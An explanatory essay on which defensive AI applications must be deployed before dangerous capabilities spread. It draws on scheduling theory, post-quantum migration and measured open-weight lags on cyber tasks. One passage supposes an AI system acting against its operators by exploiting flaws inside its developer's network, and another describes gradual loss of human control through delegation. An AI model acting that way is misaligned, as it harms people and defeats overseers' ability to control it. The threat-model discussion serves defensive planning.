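# Which defensive uses of AI must be ready before dangerous AI capabilities arrive

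## What does it mean to put defensive uses of AI in order?

Defensive uses of artificial intelligence are applications that prevent, detect or limit harm, including harm that other uses of AI make easier. For example, a criminal can use an AI system that finds security flaws in program code to break into computers, and the software's owner can use the same system to find and repair those flaws. The outcome depends partly on who runs the system first, and on whether the repair (the "patch") reaches the computers that run the software before an intruder does. If a supplier finds a flaw in March but a hospital doesn't install the patch until September, the hospital stays vulnerable for those six months.

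Putting defensive uses of AI in order means deciding which ones people should build and install first, because many defences lose much of their value if they arrive after the threats they are meant to counter.

### The basic terms

A *dangerous capability* is something an AI system can do that makes severe harm much easier, such as finding and exploiting software flaws without human help. A *defensive application* is a use of AI, or a tool built with AI, that prevents, detects or limits that harm, such as running a flaw-finding system on one's own code and fixing the flaws it finds. In cyber security, one model can be used for both attack and defence. The overlap is smaller in biology, where a system that helps someone design a pathogen does not create a stockpile of masks.

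*Lead time* runs from the start of work on a defence to the day it is in use where people need it. For the hospital, that includes building the scanning tool, testing the patch, and finding a night when staff can take the machines offline. The *deadline* is the date by which the defence must be in use, and it depends on when the matching dangerous capability reaches people or systems that would misuse it. The latest safe starting date is the deadline minus the lead time. If criminals will have a capable flaw-finder thirty months from now, and hospitals need eighteen months to get their own version working and the patches installed, work has to start within a year. If it starts six months later, the hospitals will be exposed for six months, however good the tool is.

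The *offence-defence balance* is how hard and costly it is to attack compared with defending, in a given field. An AI that finds software flaws can help either side. An attacker may need only one open flaw, while the owner has to worry about all of them, but the owner can search the code before anyone else sees it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) points out that frontier models (the most capable at a given time) could shift the balance towards defence if they find and fix flaws faster than widely available models can exploit them. The balance therefore depends partly on who has which model, and when.

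### Where the idea comes from

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) named the idea *differential technological development*, a policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. He argued that if a technology has large commercial potential and needs no rare materials or big factories, governments probably cannot stop every independent power from developing it. With some technologies, a single breach of a ban could be fatal to everyone. But people can influence how fast various technologies develop, and perhaps in what sequence.

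Bostrom's main example was self-replicating nanotechnology. He wrote that defences should be deployed before offensive capabilities become available to many independent powers, because a technology that many parties share is extremely hard to contain. He called the time between the first dangerous replicators and adequate defences against them a "period of vulnerability". He applied the same reasoning to AI and concluded that superintelligence should come early, because it would shorten this period by speeding up work on nanotechnology, whereas developing nanotechnology first would do little to reduce the risks of superintelligence. Someone who thinks superintelligence is more dangerous than nanotechnology can reject that conclusion and still use his method, which is to ask how each technology, once it exists, changes the danger from the others.

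Twenty years later, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues recast the idea for people who fund and regulate research in *Differential technology development* (2022). Their model was climate policy, where low-emission technologies reduce the harm that older ones would do. They identified defensive, safety and substitute technologies as worth advancing. A vaccine is defensive because it blocks harm from outside. Carbon capture is a safety technology because it modifies the power plant that causes the problem, and solar power is a substitute for the plant. They argued that the approach works only where someone can foresee a technology's effects and change its timing, both of which they found "sometimes viable".

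Sandberg, a co-author of *Differential Technology Development*, thinks the order in which technologies arrive can often be influenced. He writes that many technologies develop slowly and independently of one another, so their order is largely accidental. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and if they had come first, the New World would have escaped massive pandemics. The argument applies only partly to AI, because a flaw-finding tool for attackers and one for defenders may use the same underlying model, in which case both become possible at about the same time. How quickly each side puts the model to use can still be influenced.

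Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, brought the idea to a wider audience with *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), a response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. He argued that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit will not find the right direction by itself. The ozone layer, for example, is recovering because governments agreed to restore it. He called his programme *d/acc*, where the "d" stands for defensive, decentralized or differential and "acc" for acceleration. In a follow-up, *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), he described its core as building technologies that shift the offence-defence balance towards defence without handing more power to central authorities.

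That last condition separates Buterin from Bostrom, who wanted to promote surveillance technology and thought a coalition of states might have to use force to stop a dangerous technology from spreading. Buterin wants protection that does not assume "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". The disagreement affects what gets built, because a worldwide monitoring system might be ready well before its deadline and still not qualify as d/acc.

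Buterin found one objection to his programme most compelling, and it came from people working on AI safety. They argued that if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, there isn't time to build everything in his programme, so somebody also has to slow dangerous technologies. In response, he discussed legal liability and, as a stronger measure, a standing ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Such a cut would postpone the deadline without changing the lead times.

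*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, narrows the question to the order in which AI applications are developed. Forethought acknowledges that markets will produce most of the valuable applications soon after they become possible. Deliberate effort might bring a fashionable application forward by only weeks or months, but a neglected one by many months or even years. Forethought argues that even a small gain matters when AI is improving quickly, because it can decide whether a protective capability arrives before or after the matching threat. Developers can speed up an application by collecting specialised training data, writing tests that measure progress on the task, or persuading whoever controls the computing power to use it for that application.

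This argument from the pace of change does not show which pairs are close enough for a few months to matter. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) also say the effort could be wasted if the market would have filled the gap anyway or if the next generation of models makes the work obsolete. Still, Forethought prefers speeding up defences to slowing down threats, mainly because speeding up defences needs no consensus. Anyone can build a useful tool, but if one developer is persuaded not to build a risky one, another may build it instead.

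### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues offer a scheme for defence that covers more than stopping an attack already under way. They describe harm from AI as a chain in which someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, one of them uses it dangerously, and that use causes an initial harm, which then has wider effects. Much AI policy targets the early links, for example by training models to refuse certain requests or by limiting who gets access. Bernardi and colleagues focus on what can be done when those links are taken as given, which they call *adaptation*.

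They illustrate it with spear phishing, fraudulent email tailored to its recipient, which a criminal can now produce in bulk with a language model:

- **Avoid.** Make the harmful use harder or less attractive. A company can keep the names and contact details of its staff out of easy reach, so that the criminal has less to work with.
- **Defend.** Accept that the emails will arrive, and make them fail. The company can train its staff to recognise them and install tools that flag suspicious messages.
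- **Remedy.** Accept that some emails will succeed, and limit the damage. The company can keep false documents on its servers, so that a thief cannot be sure which of the stolen files are real.

In this scheme, patching a flaw counts as defending, while a hospital's backup power supply is a remedy for an attack on the grid. A defensive application, as defined above, can do any of the three jobs. Bernardi and colleagues offer their examples to help readers think of others, and do not claim they are the best available. The scheme is useful for scheduling because measures against the same threat can differ greatly in lead time and in how much foresight they need. A patch is useful only after someone has found the specific flaw it closes, whereas backup power helps whichever flaw the attacker found, and also helps in a storm.

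### Who or what the defence is against

A deadline depends on who is likely to misuse a capability, and there are three sources of danger to consider.

Individuals and small groups mostly use AI that they can buy, download or trick into misbehaving. Defenses against them must therefore be ready by the time a dangerous capability becomes widely available, which is some time after it first appears in the most advanced systems. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls this interval the "adaptation buffer". Falling costs shorten it. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing for GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Bernardi and colleagues add that terrorist groups may be more willing than governments to attack critical infrastructure, because they are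 less accountable and fear retaliation less.

States can move earlier because they have money and trained staff, and some can build advanced models or steal them. State-level attackers were dangerous even without AI, having already cut power in Ukrainian cities and damaged Iran's nuclear programme. A defence against states therefore has to be in use close to the date when the capability first exists anywhere. Fear of retaliation may hold a government back, but a hospital can hardly rely on that. Rules on private developers also give defenders little extra time because, as Buterin notes, a government's safety regulation would by default exempt its own military.

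The remaining source is an AI system that acts against its operators' wishes. If such a system can find and exploit flaws, it can do so from inside the developer's own network during training or testing, before any customer has access to it. Measures to contain it may therefore have to be ready before the public has heard of the model. It is hard to know in advance whether a given model would try to exploit flaws in this way.

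People can also lose control to AI without any break-in. Bernardi and colleagues describe a scenario in which companies, ministries and armies hand over decisions to AI because it seems to make them more efficiently. The work becomes too complex for people to check, so they bring in AI auditors. Nobody intends harm at any point. This process has no launch date, so the deadline is the point after which officials can no longer take the decisions back. A rule requiring human approval has to be in force before then.

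One patch can thus have several deadlines, depending on the adversary, and a schedule that names no adversary leaves out these differences. For example, a hospital that installs the patch a year after frontier AI models became able to find such flaws may still be ahead of local criminals, but it may have been exposed to a foreign intelligence service for most of that year.

### What "ready" means

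People call a defence ready at three different stages: prototype, product and wide use. It is a prototype when researchers show that a model can find real flaws in real programs. It is a product when the people who maintain software can obtain the tool, afford it and get help when it breaks. It is in wide use when maintainers have run the tool and written the fixes, and hospitals have installed them. Prototypes and products matter because they lead to wide use, but neither fixes the flaws on a hospital's computers. A defence therefore meets the deadline only if it is in wide use by then. Bostrom likewise asked for defences to be *deployed* first.

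These dates can be very far apart. Sandberg mentions that smallpox inoculation is documented in China from 1549 and may be several centuries older. If the older date is correct, a working method existed before European ships crossed the Atlantic, but it protected nobody in the Americas. Bernardi and colleagues similarly point out that societies took decades to act on tobacco after its harm was widely understood.

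Some of the delay in deploying a defensive tool has little to do with the technology, so people can start reducing it early. Forethought suggests improving interfaces, building a brand that users trust and preparing institutions to adopt a tool before the underlying AI is good enough. People can then use the tool as soon as the model is ready.

How widely a defence must be used varies from one defence to another. A bank that patches its servers gains protection even if its neighbour does nothing, but with infectious disease each person's risk depends on what others do. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that dies out although only 60 per cent of people follow the basic advice to wear a mask when an air tester detects the virus and to stay home if they test positive. That is enough in his story because air filters already running in buildings everywhere cut transmission before anyone has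 to act. The figure is invented, but a real schedule needs a similar one for each defence, giving the share of buildings, servers or people that must have it before the deadline.

Even full coverage can fail against an attack the defence was not designed for. Bostrom recalls that Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice accidentally produced a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated animal and half of the vaccinated ones.

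## Why rank defences by deadline instead of by size of benefit?

A funder who ranks defences by how much harm each would prevent may miss the deadlines for some of them. If a smaller defence has to be in use by next spring and a larger one can wait two years, starting with the larger one may lose the benefit of the smaller one and gain nothing in return. Ranking by size of benefit works if a defence is worth the same whenever it arrives.

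### What a few months are worth

The argument for looking at dates comes mainly from *AI Tools for Existential Security*, a Forethought paper by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt. They expect the market to build most of the valuable tools before long anyway, so a funder who pays for one should take credit only for the benefit from the extra months people have it.

Getting most tools a few months early gains only a few months of ordinary use. If a tool for summarising medical records does 120 units of good a year, getting it three months early gains 30 units.

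For a tool that counters a threat, the gain from speeding it up can instead depend on when it would otherwise arrive. Suppose a flaw-finding tool does only 20 units of good in an ordinary year, but prevents a single loss of 500 if it is in wide use before criminals get a comparable tool in month 18. Moving it from month 20 to month 17 gains 5 from ordinary use and 500 from the prevented loss. Moving it from month 30 to month 27 gains only 5 because it still arrives too late, and moving it from month 14 to month 11 gains only 5 because it would have been in time anyway.

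These figures are invented, but they show why the argument relies on cases where the defence and the threat would arrive at about the same time. If nobody knows when the threat will arrive, the funder can count only the 500 multiplied by the chance that it arrives in those three months.

Forethought argues that a funder's project can still help even if companies respond by putting their own money elsewhere, because they might take a year or two to adjust, and a temporary lead is enough if it covers the dangerous period. It also suggests choosing work that markets underfund or that AI will be slow to automate, such as experiments that must wait for living things to grow.

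The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, makes a related argument in its 2025 foreword to *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of project proposals. It describes AI progress as path-dependent, meaning that what people build early affects what they build later. Applications with plenty of training data and few physical obstacles improve fastest, so assembling the right data for defenders might get the defensive use of a model working before the offensive one.

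IFP supports this with cases in which the United States changed the course of a technology. One is Operation Warp Speed, the government's programme for COVID vaccines. Public money and faster regulation helped produce an mRNA vaccine in nine months, which IFP says was more than ten times faster than normal. This is good evidence that governments can cut lead times, although the vaccine still arrived after the pandemic had begun.

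Other examples in the foreword are less encouraging for planners, because the people whose early choices mattered weren't trying to shape AI. The transformer, the design behind most of today's leading AI models, came out of Google's work on language for its search engine, and the chips that train those models descend from chips for video games.

### One team, three defences

A small example shows how deadlines and size of benefit interact. In it, one team can work on only one defence at a time, and we assume for now that a defence is worth nothing if it misses its deadline.

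| Defence | Months of work | Value if on time | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 100 | month 24 |
| B | 6 | 40 | month 6 |
| C | 12 | 60 | month 18 |

If the team starts with the most valuable defence and works down, it finishes A in month 6, C in month 18 and B in month 24. B is eighteen months late, so the team earns 160 out of a possible 200. If the team works in order of deadline, it finishes B in month 6, C in month 18 and A in month 24, and earns the full 200, because A is worth as much in month 24 as in month 6. This is the only one of the six possible orders that meets every deadline.

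Scheduling researchers call this the earliest-due-date rule, or Jackson's rule, after R. Jackson, who studied it in the 1950s. Kwon (2016) proves in the lecture notes *IEOR E8100, Scheduling Algorithms* that if any order meets all the deadlines, the earliest-due-date order does too.

The proof works by swapping adjacent jobs. If a plan meets every deadline but does a job due in month 20 just before one due in month 15, the two can be swapped without making either late. The month-15 job finishes earlier than before, and the month-20 job finishes when the month-15 job used to, which was no later than month 15. Repeating such swaps puts any plan that meets every deadline into deadline order without making any job late, regardless of how much each job is worth.

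If A's deadline moves up from month 24 to month 18, no order can meet every deadline, because the three defences need 24 months of work and all are due within 18. The team can finish A and C on time for a total benefit of 160, A and B for 140, or B and C for 100. The best choice is to drop B, even though it has the earliest deadline. A team that followed the deadline rule would start with B and end up with 140 or 100, depending on which defence it worked on next.

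The team can therefore work in deadline order when it can meet every deadline, and use the size of each benefit to choose what to drop when it can't. *Compressing the Lawler-Moore Dynamic Program for Weighted Tardy Jobs* (Jansen, Schumacher and Wambsganz, 2026) explains that at least one of the best plans always does the remaining jobs in deadline order, so the team can keep to that order even after dropping something.

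It also matters whether the team counts defences or adds up their value. NYU Stern's *Basic Scheduling Algorithms for Single Machine Problems* describes J. M. Moore's 1968 method for schedules with too much work. The planner adds jobs in deadline order and, whenever one would finish late, drops the longest job added so far. This minimises the number of late jobs but ignores how much each job is worth. In the example, the planner would drop C because it takes twelve months, leaving a total value of 140 instead of 160. A funder who counts only the defences that arrive on time would see no difference, since two out of three do either way.

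Finding the most valuable set is harder in principle. Jansen and colleagues note that it is one of the 21 problems Richard Karp originally proved to be NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case. If all the jobs share one deadline, it becomes the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit in a bag. But a funder comparing a dozen defences has only 4,096 possible sets to check, which a computer can do instantly. The main difficulty is getting believable values, durations and deadlines to put into the calculation.

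The team may also refuse to give up any of the three defences. With a second team working alongside it, all three would be ready by month 12. Without a second team, somebody has to postpone the threat. IFP recommends both approaches for parts of biosecurity, where it expects defences to spread too slowly to stop the worst pandemics. It wants companies that make DNA to order to screen their orders and customers while others build the defences.

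### When a late defence still helps

Few defences become worthless the day after their deadline. Kwon distinguishes hard deadlines, where missing one counts as a failure of the whole system, from soft ones, where lateness only makes the result worse. A hospital that installs backup power after an attack on the grid is too late for that attack but ready for the next one.

This changes which defence the team should delay. Suppose A's deadline is still month 18, B keeps a tenth of its value if it is late, and C keeps four fifths. Doing A and C on time and B late earns 164, while doing B and A on time and C late earns 188. C is still more valuable than B, but it loses only 12 units by being late, while B loses 36. The choice depends on how much value each defence loses by being late, and that loss can be small even for a very valuable defence.

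Some harms have no deadline because they are already happening. Criminals send fraudulent emails every day, and each month without a better filter does roughly as much harm as the last. For harms like this, planners can use Smith's rule, a standard result that *Lawler-Moore Speedups via Additive Combinatorics* (2026) reviews. They divide the harm each defence would prevent per month by the months needed to build it, and start with the defence that scores highest. If the values of A, B and C were monthly harms prevented, A would go first, then B, then C. Size affects the order in this case, so the argument for ranking by deadline is strongest when harm rises sharply at a particular time.

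A planner might instead worry most about the single worst delay. In *An n Job, One Machine Sequencing Algorithm*, Moore (1968) extended his method to jobs whose penalties rise as they wait, to minimise the largest penalty. That would suit a planner who could tolerate several minor failures but not one disaster.

Defences also depend on one another, so a prerequisite must be finished early enough for the job that needs it to meet its own deadline. Under the original deadlines, A is due in month 24. But if C is a tool that the team must train on data from A, then A has to be finished by month 6, because C takes twelve months and is due in month 18. The team now has two six-month jobs, A and B, due in month 6, so the plan that earned 200 no longer works. The best it can do is drop B and earn 160.

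A list that gives each defence its own deadline would leave this out. Forethought similarly says in a footnote that a protective capability has to arrive early enough for people to build the systems that depend on it.

Installation causes a related problem, because much of it happens after the team has finished building a tool. Suppose two flaw-finding tools each take six months to build and are both due in month 24, but hospitals need twelve months to install one and two months to install the other. The team should first build the one that takes longer to install, so that hospitals can install it while the team builds the other. Kwon's notes treat this installation period as a "delivery time", which can overlap with work on other jobs.

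Two further assumptions fit AI badly. *Elements of Scheduling* (Lenstra and Shmoys, 2020) collects work on models where the planner knows all the data exactly and a job takes the same time whenever someone does it. But a stronger AI model next year might do in three months what takes twelve today, which can be a reason to wait. Some jobs also can't start until a suitable model exists. Kwon shows that if the team can interrupt its work, it should always switch to the available job with the earliest deadline. If the team can't interrupt its work, it may do better to sit idle for a month than to begin a long job just before an urgent one becomes available.

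### Timing work against a distant risk

People who expected to have decades gave more mixed advice. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that people see distant threats less clearly than close ones, so early work to protect humanity's long-term future may address the wrong risk or solve a problem that others would have solved anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

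Ord listed other kinds of work that gain from an early start: correcting a mistaken course, improving skills and organisations, and recruiting people. He thought an hour spent recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of labour later. He also included work that has to happen in stages, as when builders finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. This last reason is close to the idea of lead time, but he was least sure of it. The business examples he knew suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

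Ord was planning for a period of 25 to 35 years, based on a survey in which the median respondent expected an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among leading researchers. His advice doesn't carry over easily to a defence needed in eighteen months, because recruitment has little time to produce results by then and people can usually see a threat that close fairly well.

Cotton-Barratt, who later co-wrote the Forethought paper, argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) that uncertainty about when a threat will arrive is a reason to do more direct work early. Only people working now can prepare for a threat that comes soon, while many people will have a chance to work on one that comes late. An extra researcher also tends to achieve more on a problem that has few researchers.

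He put this into a formula comparing AI that arrives within twenty years ("soon", or S) with AI that arrives in the five decades after that ("later", or L). The value of a little extra work on S, relative to L, is

*p*(S)/*p*(L) × *n*(S)/*n*(L) × *r*(L)/*r*(S)

Here *p* is the probability of facing each problem, *n* is how relevant today's work will turn out to be, and *r* is the total effort the problem will receive before people need a solution. The last ratio is inverted because each unit of work adds less when the total effort is larger.

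Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated how valuable extra work on the case where AI comes soon is, compared with the case where it comes later. They thought the early case was much less likely, with a median ratio of 0.22, but their medians for the other two factors were 1.5 and 10. Multiplied together, the three give 3.3, so extra work on the early case came out about three times as valuable.

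The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Estimates for the last ratio ran from 1.4 to 30, and using 1.4 instead of 10 brings the answer below 0.5, which favours work on the later case. Cotton-Barratt also tried a model in which work done today attracts more work in future, which made the later case about 1.5 times as valuable as the early one. He concluded only that the models weakly supported more attention to early scenarios. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* also favours spending more now. For scheduling defences, Cotton-Barratt's reasoning is more useful than his numbers. It implies that a defence that might be due early deserves more attention than the probability of that early date alone would suggest, because fewer people will get the chance to work on it.

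### A precedent in cryptography

Cryptographers already have to schedule a defence against a threat with no known date. A large enough quantum computer could break the public-key encryption that protects most internet traffic. Nobody has built one, but cryptographers have replacement methods, called post-quantum cryptography, that run on ordinary computers and should resist it.

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, proposed a test for whether an organisation will change its encryption in time. Let *x* be the number of years its data must stay secret, *y* the years it needs to change its encryption, and *z* the years until someone has a code-breaking quantum computer. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, the organisation has a problem. The secrecy period counts because a spy can copy encrypted data today and store it until a quantum computer can decrypt it.

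Suppose a quantum computer that can break a hospital's current encryption arrives in fifteen years, and the hospital's records must stay secret for ten. Anything the hospital encrypts with the old method after year 5 will still be sensitive when the computer arrives, so it must finish changing its systems by year 5. The change takes eight years, so the hospital should have started three years ago.

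The same computer creates a different deadline for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or published a program. A forger can't use the computer before it exists, so there is no secrecy period to subtract if nobody will rely on a signature after that date. But equipment that will still accept old signatures when the computer arrives needs replacing before then, which can take many years.

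Governments have set dates without knowing *z*. The American standards agency NIST began looking for replacement methods in 2016 and published its first three finished standards in August 2024. Its draft transition plan of November 2024 would discourage the weaker of the common key sizes after 2030 and disallow all the vulnerable public-key methods after 2035. In March 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to work out by 2028 what they need to change, complete the most important changes by 2031 and finish by 2035. A European Union roadmap of June 2025 asks member states to start by the end of 2026 and to protect high-risk uses by the end of 2030. Google announced in March 2026 that it aimed to complete its own migration by 2029.

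The British and European plans use both principles from the three-defence example. They set a final date for everyone and put the most important systems first, since organisations can't change everything at once. The precedent has limits, though, because nobody yet knows whether these dates are early enough. The threats also differ, since quantum computers need specialised hardware, whereas anyone can copy an open-weight AI model (one whose trained parameters are free to download) as soon as its developer releases it.

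The messaging service Signal began adding post-quantum protection in 2023, and Apple followed with iMessage in 2024, both ahead of the official dates. A later upgrade could not protect messages that an eavesdropper had already copied.

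## How long do defenders have once a dangerous capability appears?

Defenders often get some warning of dangerous AI capabilities, whereas nobody can say when a code-breaking quantum computer will arrive. Helen Toner calls this warning period the *adaptation buffer*. It starts when people can clearly see what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, and ends when the capability is widely available. In most measurements from 2026, the best downloadable models are two to seven months behind the best closed ones, which is less time than many defences take to prepare.

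### Why capabilities spread

Toner bases her argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* on two trends. Training the best model in the world is getting more expensive, but once someone has reached a given level of performance, the cost of matching it falls quickly. She writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

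Toner therefore separates two kinds of policy target. A *frontier target* is whatever systems are most advanced at the time. Governments can track these because few organisations can afford to train them. A *fixed-capability target* is one particular ability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid. More people can afford that ability each year, so a government that wants to restrict it has to watch more and more people. Toner thinks export controls on chips could limit how many players build the largest clusters, but would not stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement.

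Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the same process with a simple model. In slightly simplified notation, the performance *p* of an AI model is

*p* = *a*(*h*(*i*))

Here *i* is the money its developer spends on computing for training. The function *h* turns money into computation and depends on hardware prices, while *a* turns computation into performance and depends on the quality of the algorithms. As both improve, a given level of performance gets cheaper and more people can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the *access effect*. They also describe a *performance effect*, in which a given budget buys more performance, so the biggest spenders keep moving ahead.

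The access effect can be very large. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computation a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the computation needed for image recognition every nine months. If a dangerous capability followed both trends, the cost of training a model with it would halve about every six and a half months, falling from $100 million to $100,000 in about five and a half years. Other kinds of AI may improve faster or slower than image recognition.

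The performance effect might help defenders, because the largest developers should already have a better flaw-finding model by the time individuals can train one. This advantage shrinks if performance stops improving, because others then catch up. It may also fail in biology, where Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one. Some biological models also need little computation from the start. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, needed about a thousandth as much as GPT-3, so a dangerous model of this type might not come from a large developer.

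The basic version of this model assumes that people can only use AI systems they train themselves. In practice, some developers publish their systems' weights (the trained parameters), and anyone who downloads them avoids the cost of training. This is why the gap can be months instead of years.

### Restricting access or adapting to its loss

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang have argued for nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous models away from malicious actors altogether. They would do this by tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft, and building in safeguards that make models refuse to help with attacks. As Toner describes the argument, AI could make massively harmful attacks much easier, some people would attempt them, society can't reliably stop them, and one success could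 be catastrophic.

Toner agrees with all of this except the remedy, which she compares to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where a bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could start with enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Restrictions on a fixed AI capability would likewise become more invasive and less effective. She would use limited restrictions to gain time for helping infrastructure operators improve their security, putting new AI capabilities into defensive software, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring. She says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers these measures only as a sketch.

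The two sides sometimes disagree less than they seem to. Toner finds that many people who call for nonproliferation really want to delay open releases by a year or two so that defenders can prepare, which is close to her own view. Much of the remaining disagreement depends on whether a good defence exists and can spread during the delay. If so, a short delay is enough; otherwise, the case for restricting access for as long as possible is much stronger, even if the restrictions eventually fail. Pilz and colleagues support both approaches, and want governments to prepare ways to restrict capabilities that heavily favour attackers.

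Toner acknowledges that adaptation could fail. If AI advances very quickly, several new threats could arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. Even a single threat could leave too little time to adapt, or require changes that infrastructure operators find too hard to make. She also limits her argument to misuse by people. She is much less hopeful about adapting to a loss of control, because societies have long experience with dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

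### How far behind are open-weight models?

The research organisation Epoch AI compares models on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. Epoch AI had earlier found a gap of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

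The four-month figure comes from a lenient test, which counts open-weight models as having caught up even when they probably still score slightly lower. With a stricter test, the gap is six months. Epoch AI adds that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily for the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers of closed models also keep some of their best models unreleased, but that gives defenders extra time only if the developers tell them what those models can do.

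A more recent comparison, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), found a shorter gap for one model. It used another general index and counted the days from the release of a closed model to the release of open weights that matched its score. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights came out on 4 November 2026, the gap was 64 days. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared, but defenders would have had only the first 64 days to prepare for capabilities that arrived with the closed model. For Ergo, an open-weight model from Amazon, the gap at release was 175 days.

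General indexes may not track the capabilities that matter for a particular attack. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the gap for cyber attacks alone. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek, in two ways:

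- **Separate tasks.** The models had five attempts at each of 70 tasks, such as finding a flaw or analysing a program, at levels from non-expert to expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.
- **A whole attack.** The models tried to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than a model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier even then, so its gap on this test was larger than AISI's overall range.

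The simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI treats their results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than separate tasks. It also warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities, so a biosecurity planner can't use these figures to estimate how much time there is. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a gap of 6-7 months for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3, using Epoch AI's cyber index. Because the tests differ, the higher figure doesn't show that the gap widened after July.

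The price of an attempt matters too. In November the testing company Vals compared an OpenAI model, available only to approved users, with an open-weight DeepSeek model on simulated company networks. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian account of the tests, the OpenAI model met about 81 per cent of its objectives and the DeepSeek model met 73 per cent. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's, so an attacker could make at least five attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with OpenAI's.

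The largest open-weight models need more memory than an ordinary home computer has, although an attacker can rent suitable machines. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match frontier performance within a year. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, found that, across more than 5,000 open models, the size needed to reach one benchmark score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri cautions that developers may have tuned small models to score well on benchmarks without making them equally useful. Once a model with a dangerous capability can run on a home computer, controls on large computing clusters can no longer stop anyone from using it.

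These gaps are short compared with the time many defences need. Suppose again that hospitals need eighteen months to get a flaw-finding tool working and install the patches. If an open-weight model gains the dangerous capability six months after a frontier model does, the hospitals have to start a year before the frontier model has it to finish in time.

Being late doesn't always lead to immediate disaster. Lambert had claimed that GLM-5.3 matched the hacking ability of Claude Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model, and that little had changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released. A wave of serious software flaws then came to light in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for what was coming. He also pointed out that finding a flaw is only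 one step in an attack. One quiet month is weak evidence, because criminals also need time to adopt new tools.

### What changes the length of the buffer

A developer can lengthen the buffer by releasing a model in stages, for example to vetted security teams before the public. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 through its own services on 14 August 2026. It planned to publish the weights about two weeks later, after more safety work, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving safety as a reason for such a delay. Two weeks adds little to a gap of several months, but other developers could copy the practice and wait longer. Özcan, Petropoulos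 and Reddel (2025) argue in *Beyond the Binary* that developers should show a model is safe enough before they publish its weights, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

Protecting unreleased weights matters for the same reason. Pilz and colleagues expect that rival companies, states and major terrorist groups may try to steal them. A successful thief gets the capability at once, and defenders who don't know about the theft will think they still have months to prepare.

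Defenders also get a longer buffer if forecasts warn them before a capability appears. Toner recommends trials that compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without a model's help. When OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known pathogens, she thought the buffer for that capability had already begun. If a forecast gives six months' notice and an open-weight model matches the frontier six months after the capability appears, defenders have a year, which would still leave the hospitals six months late.

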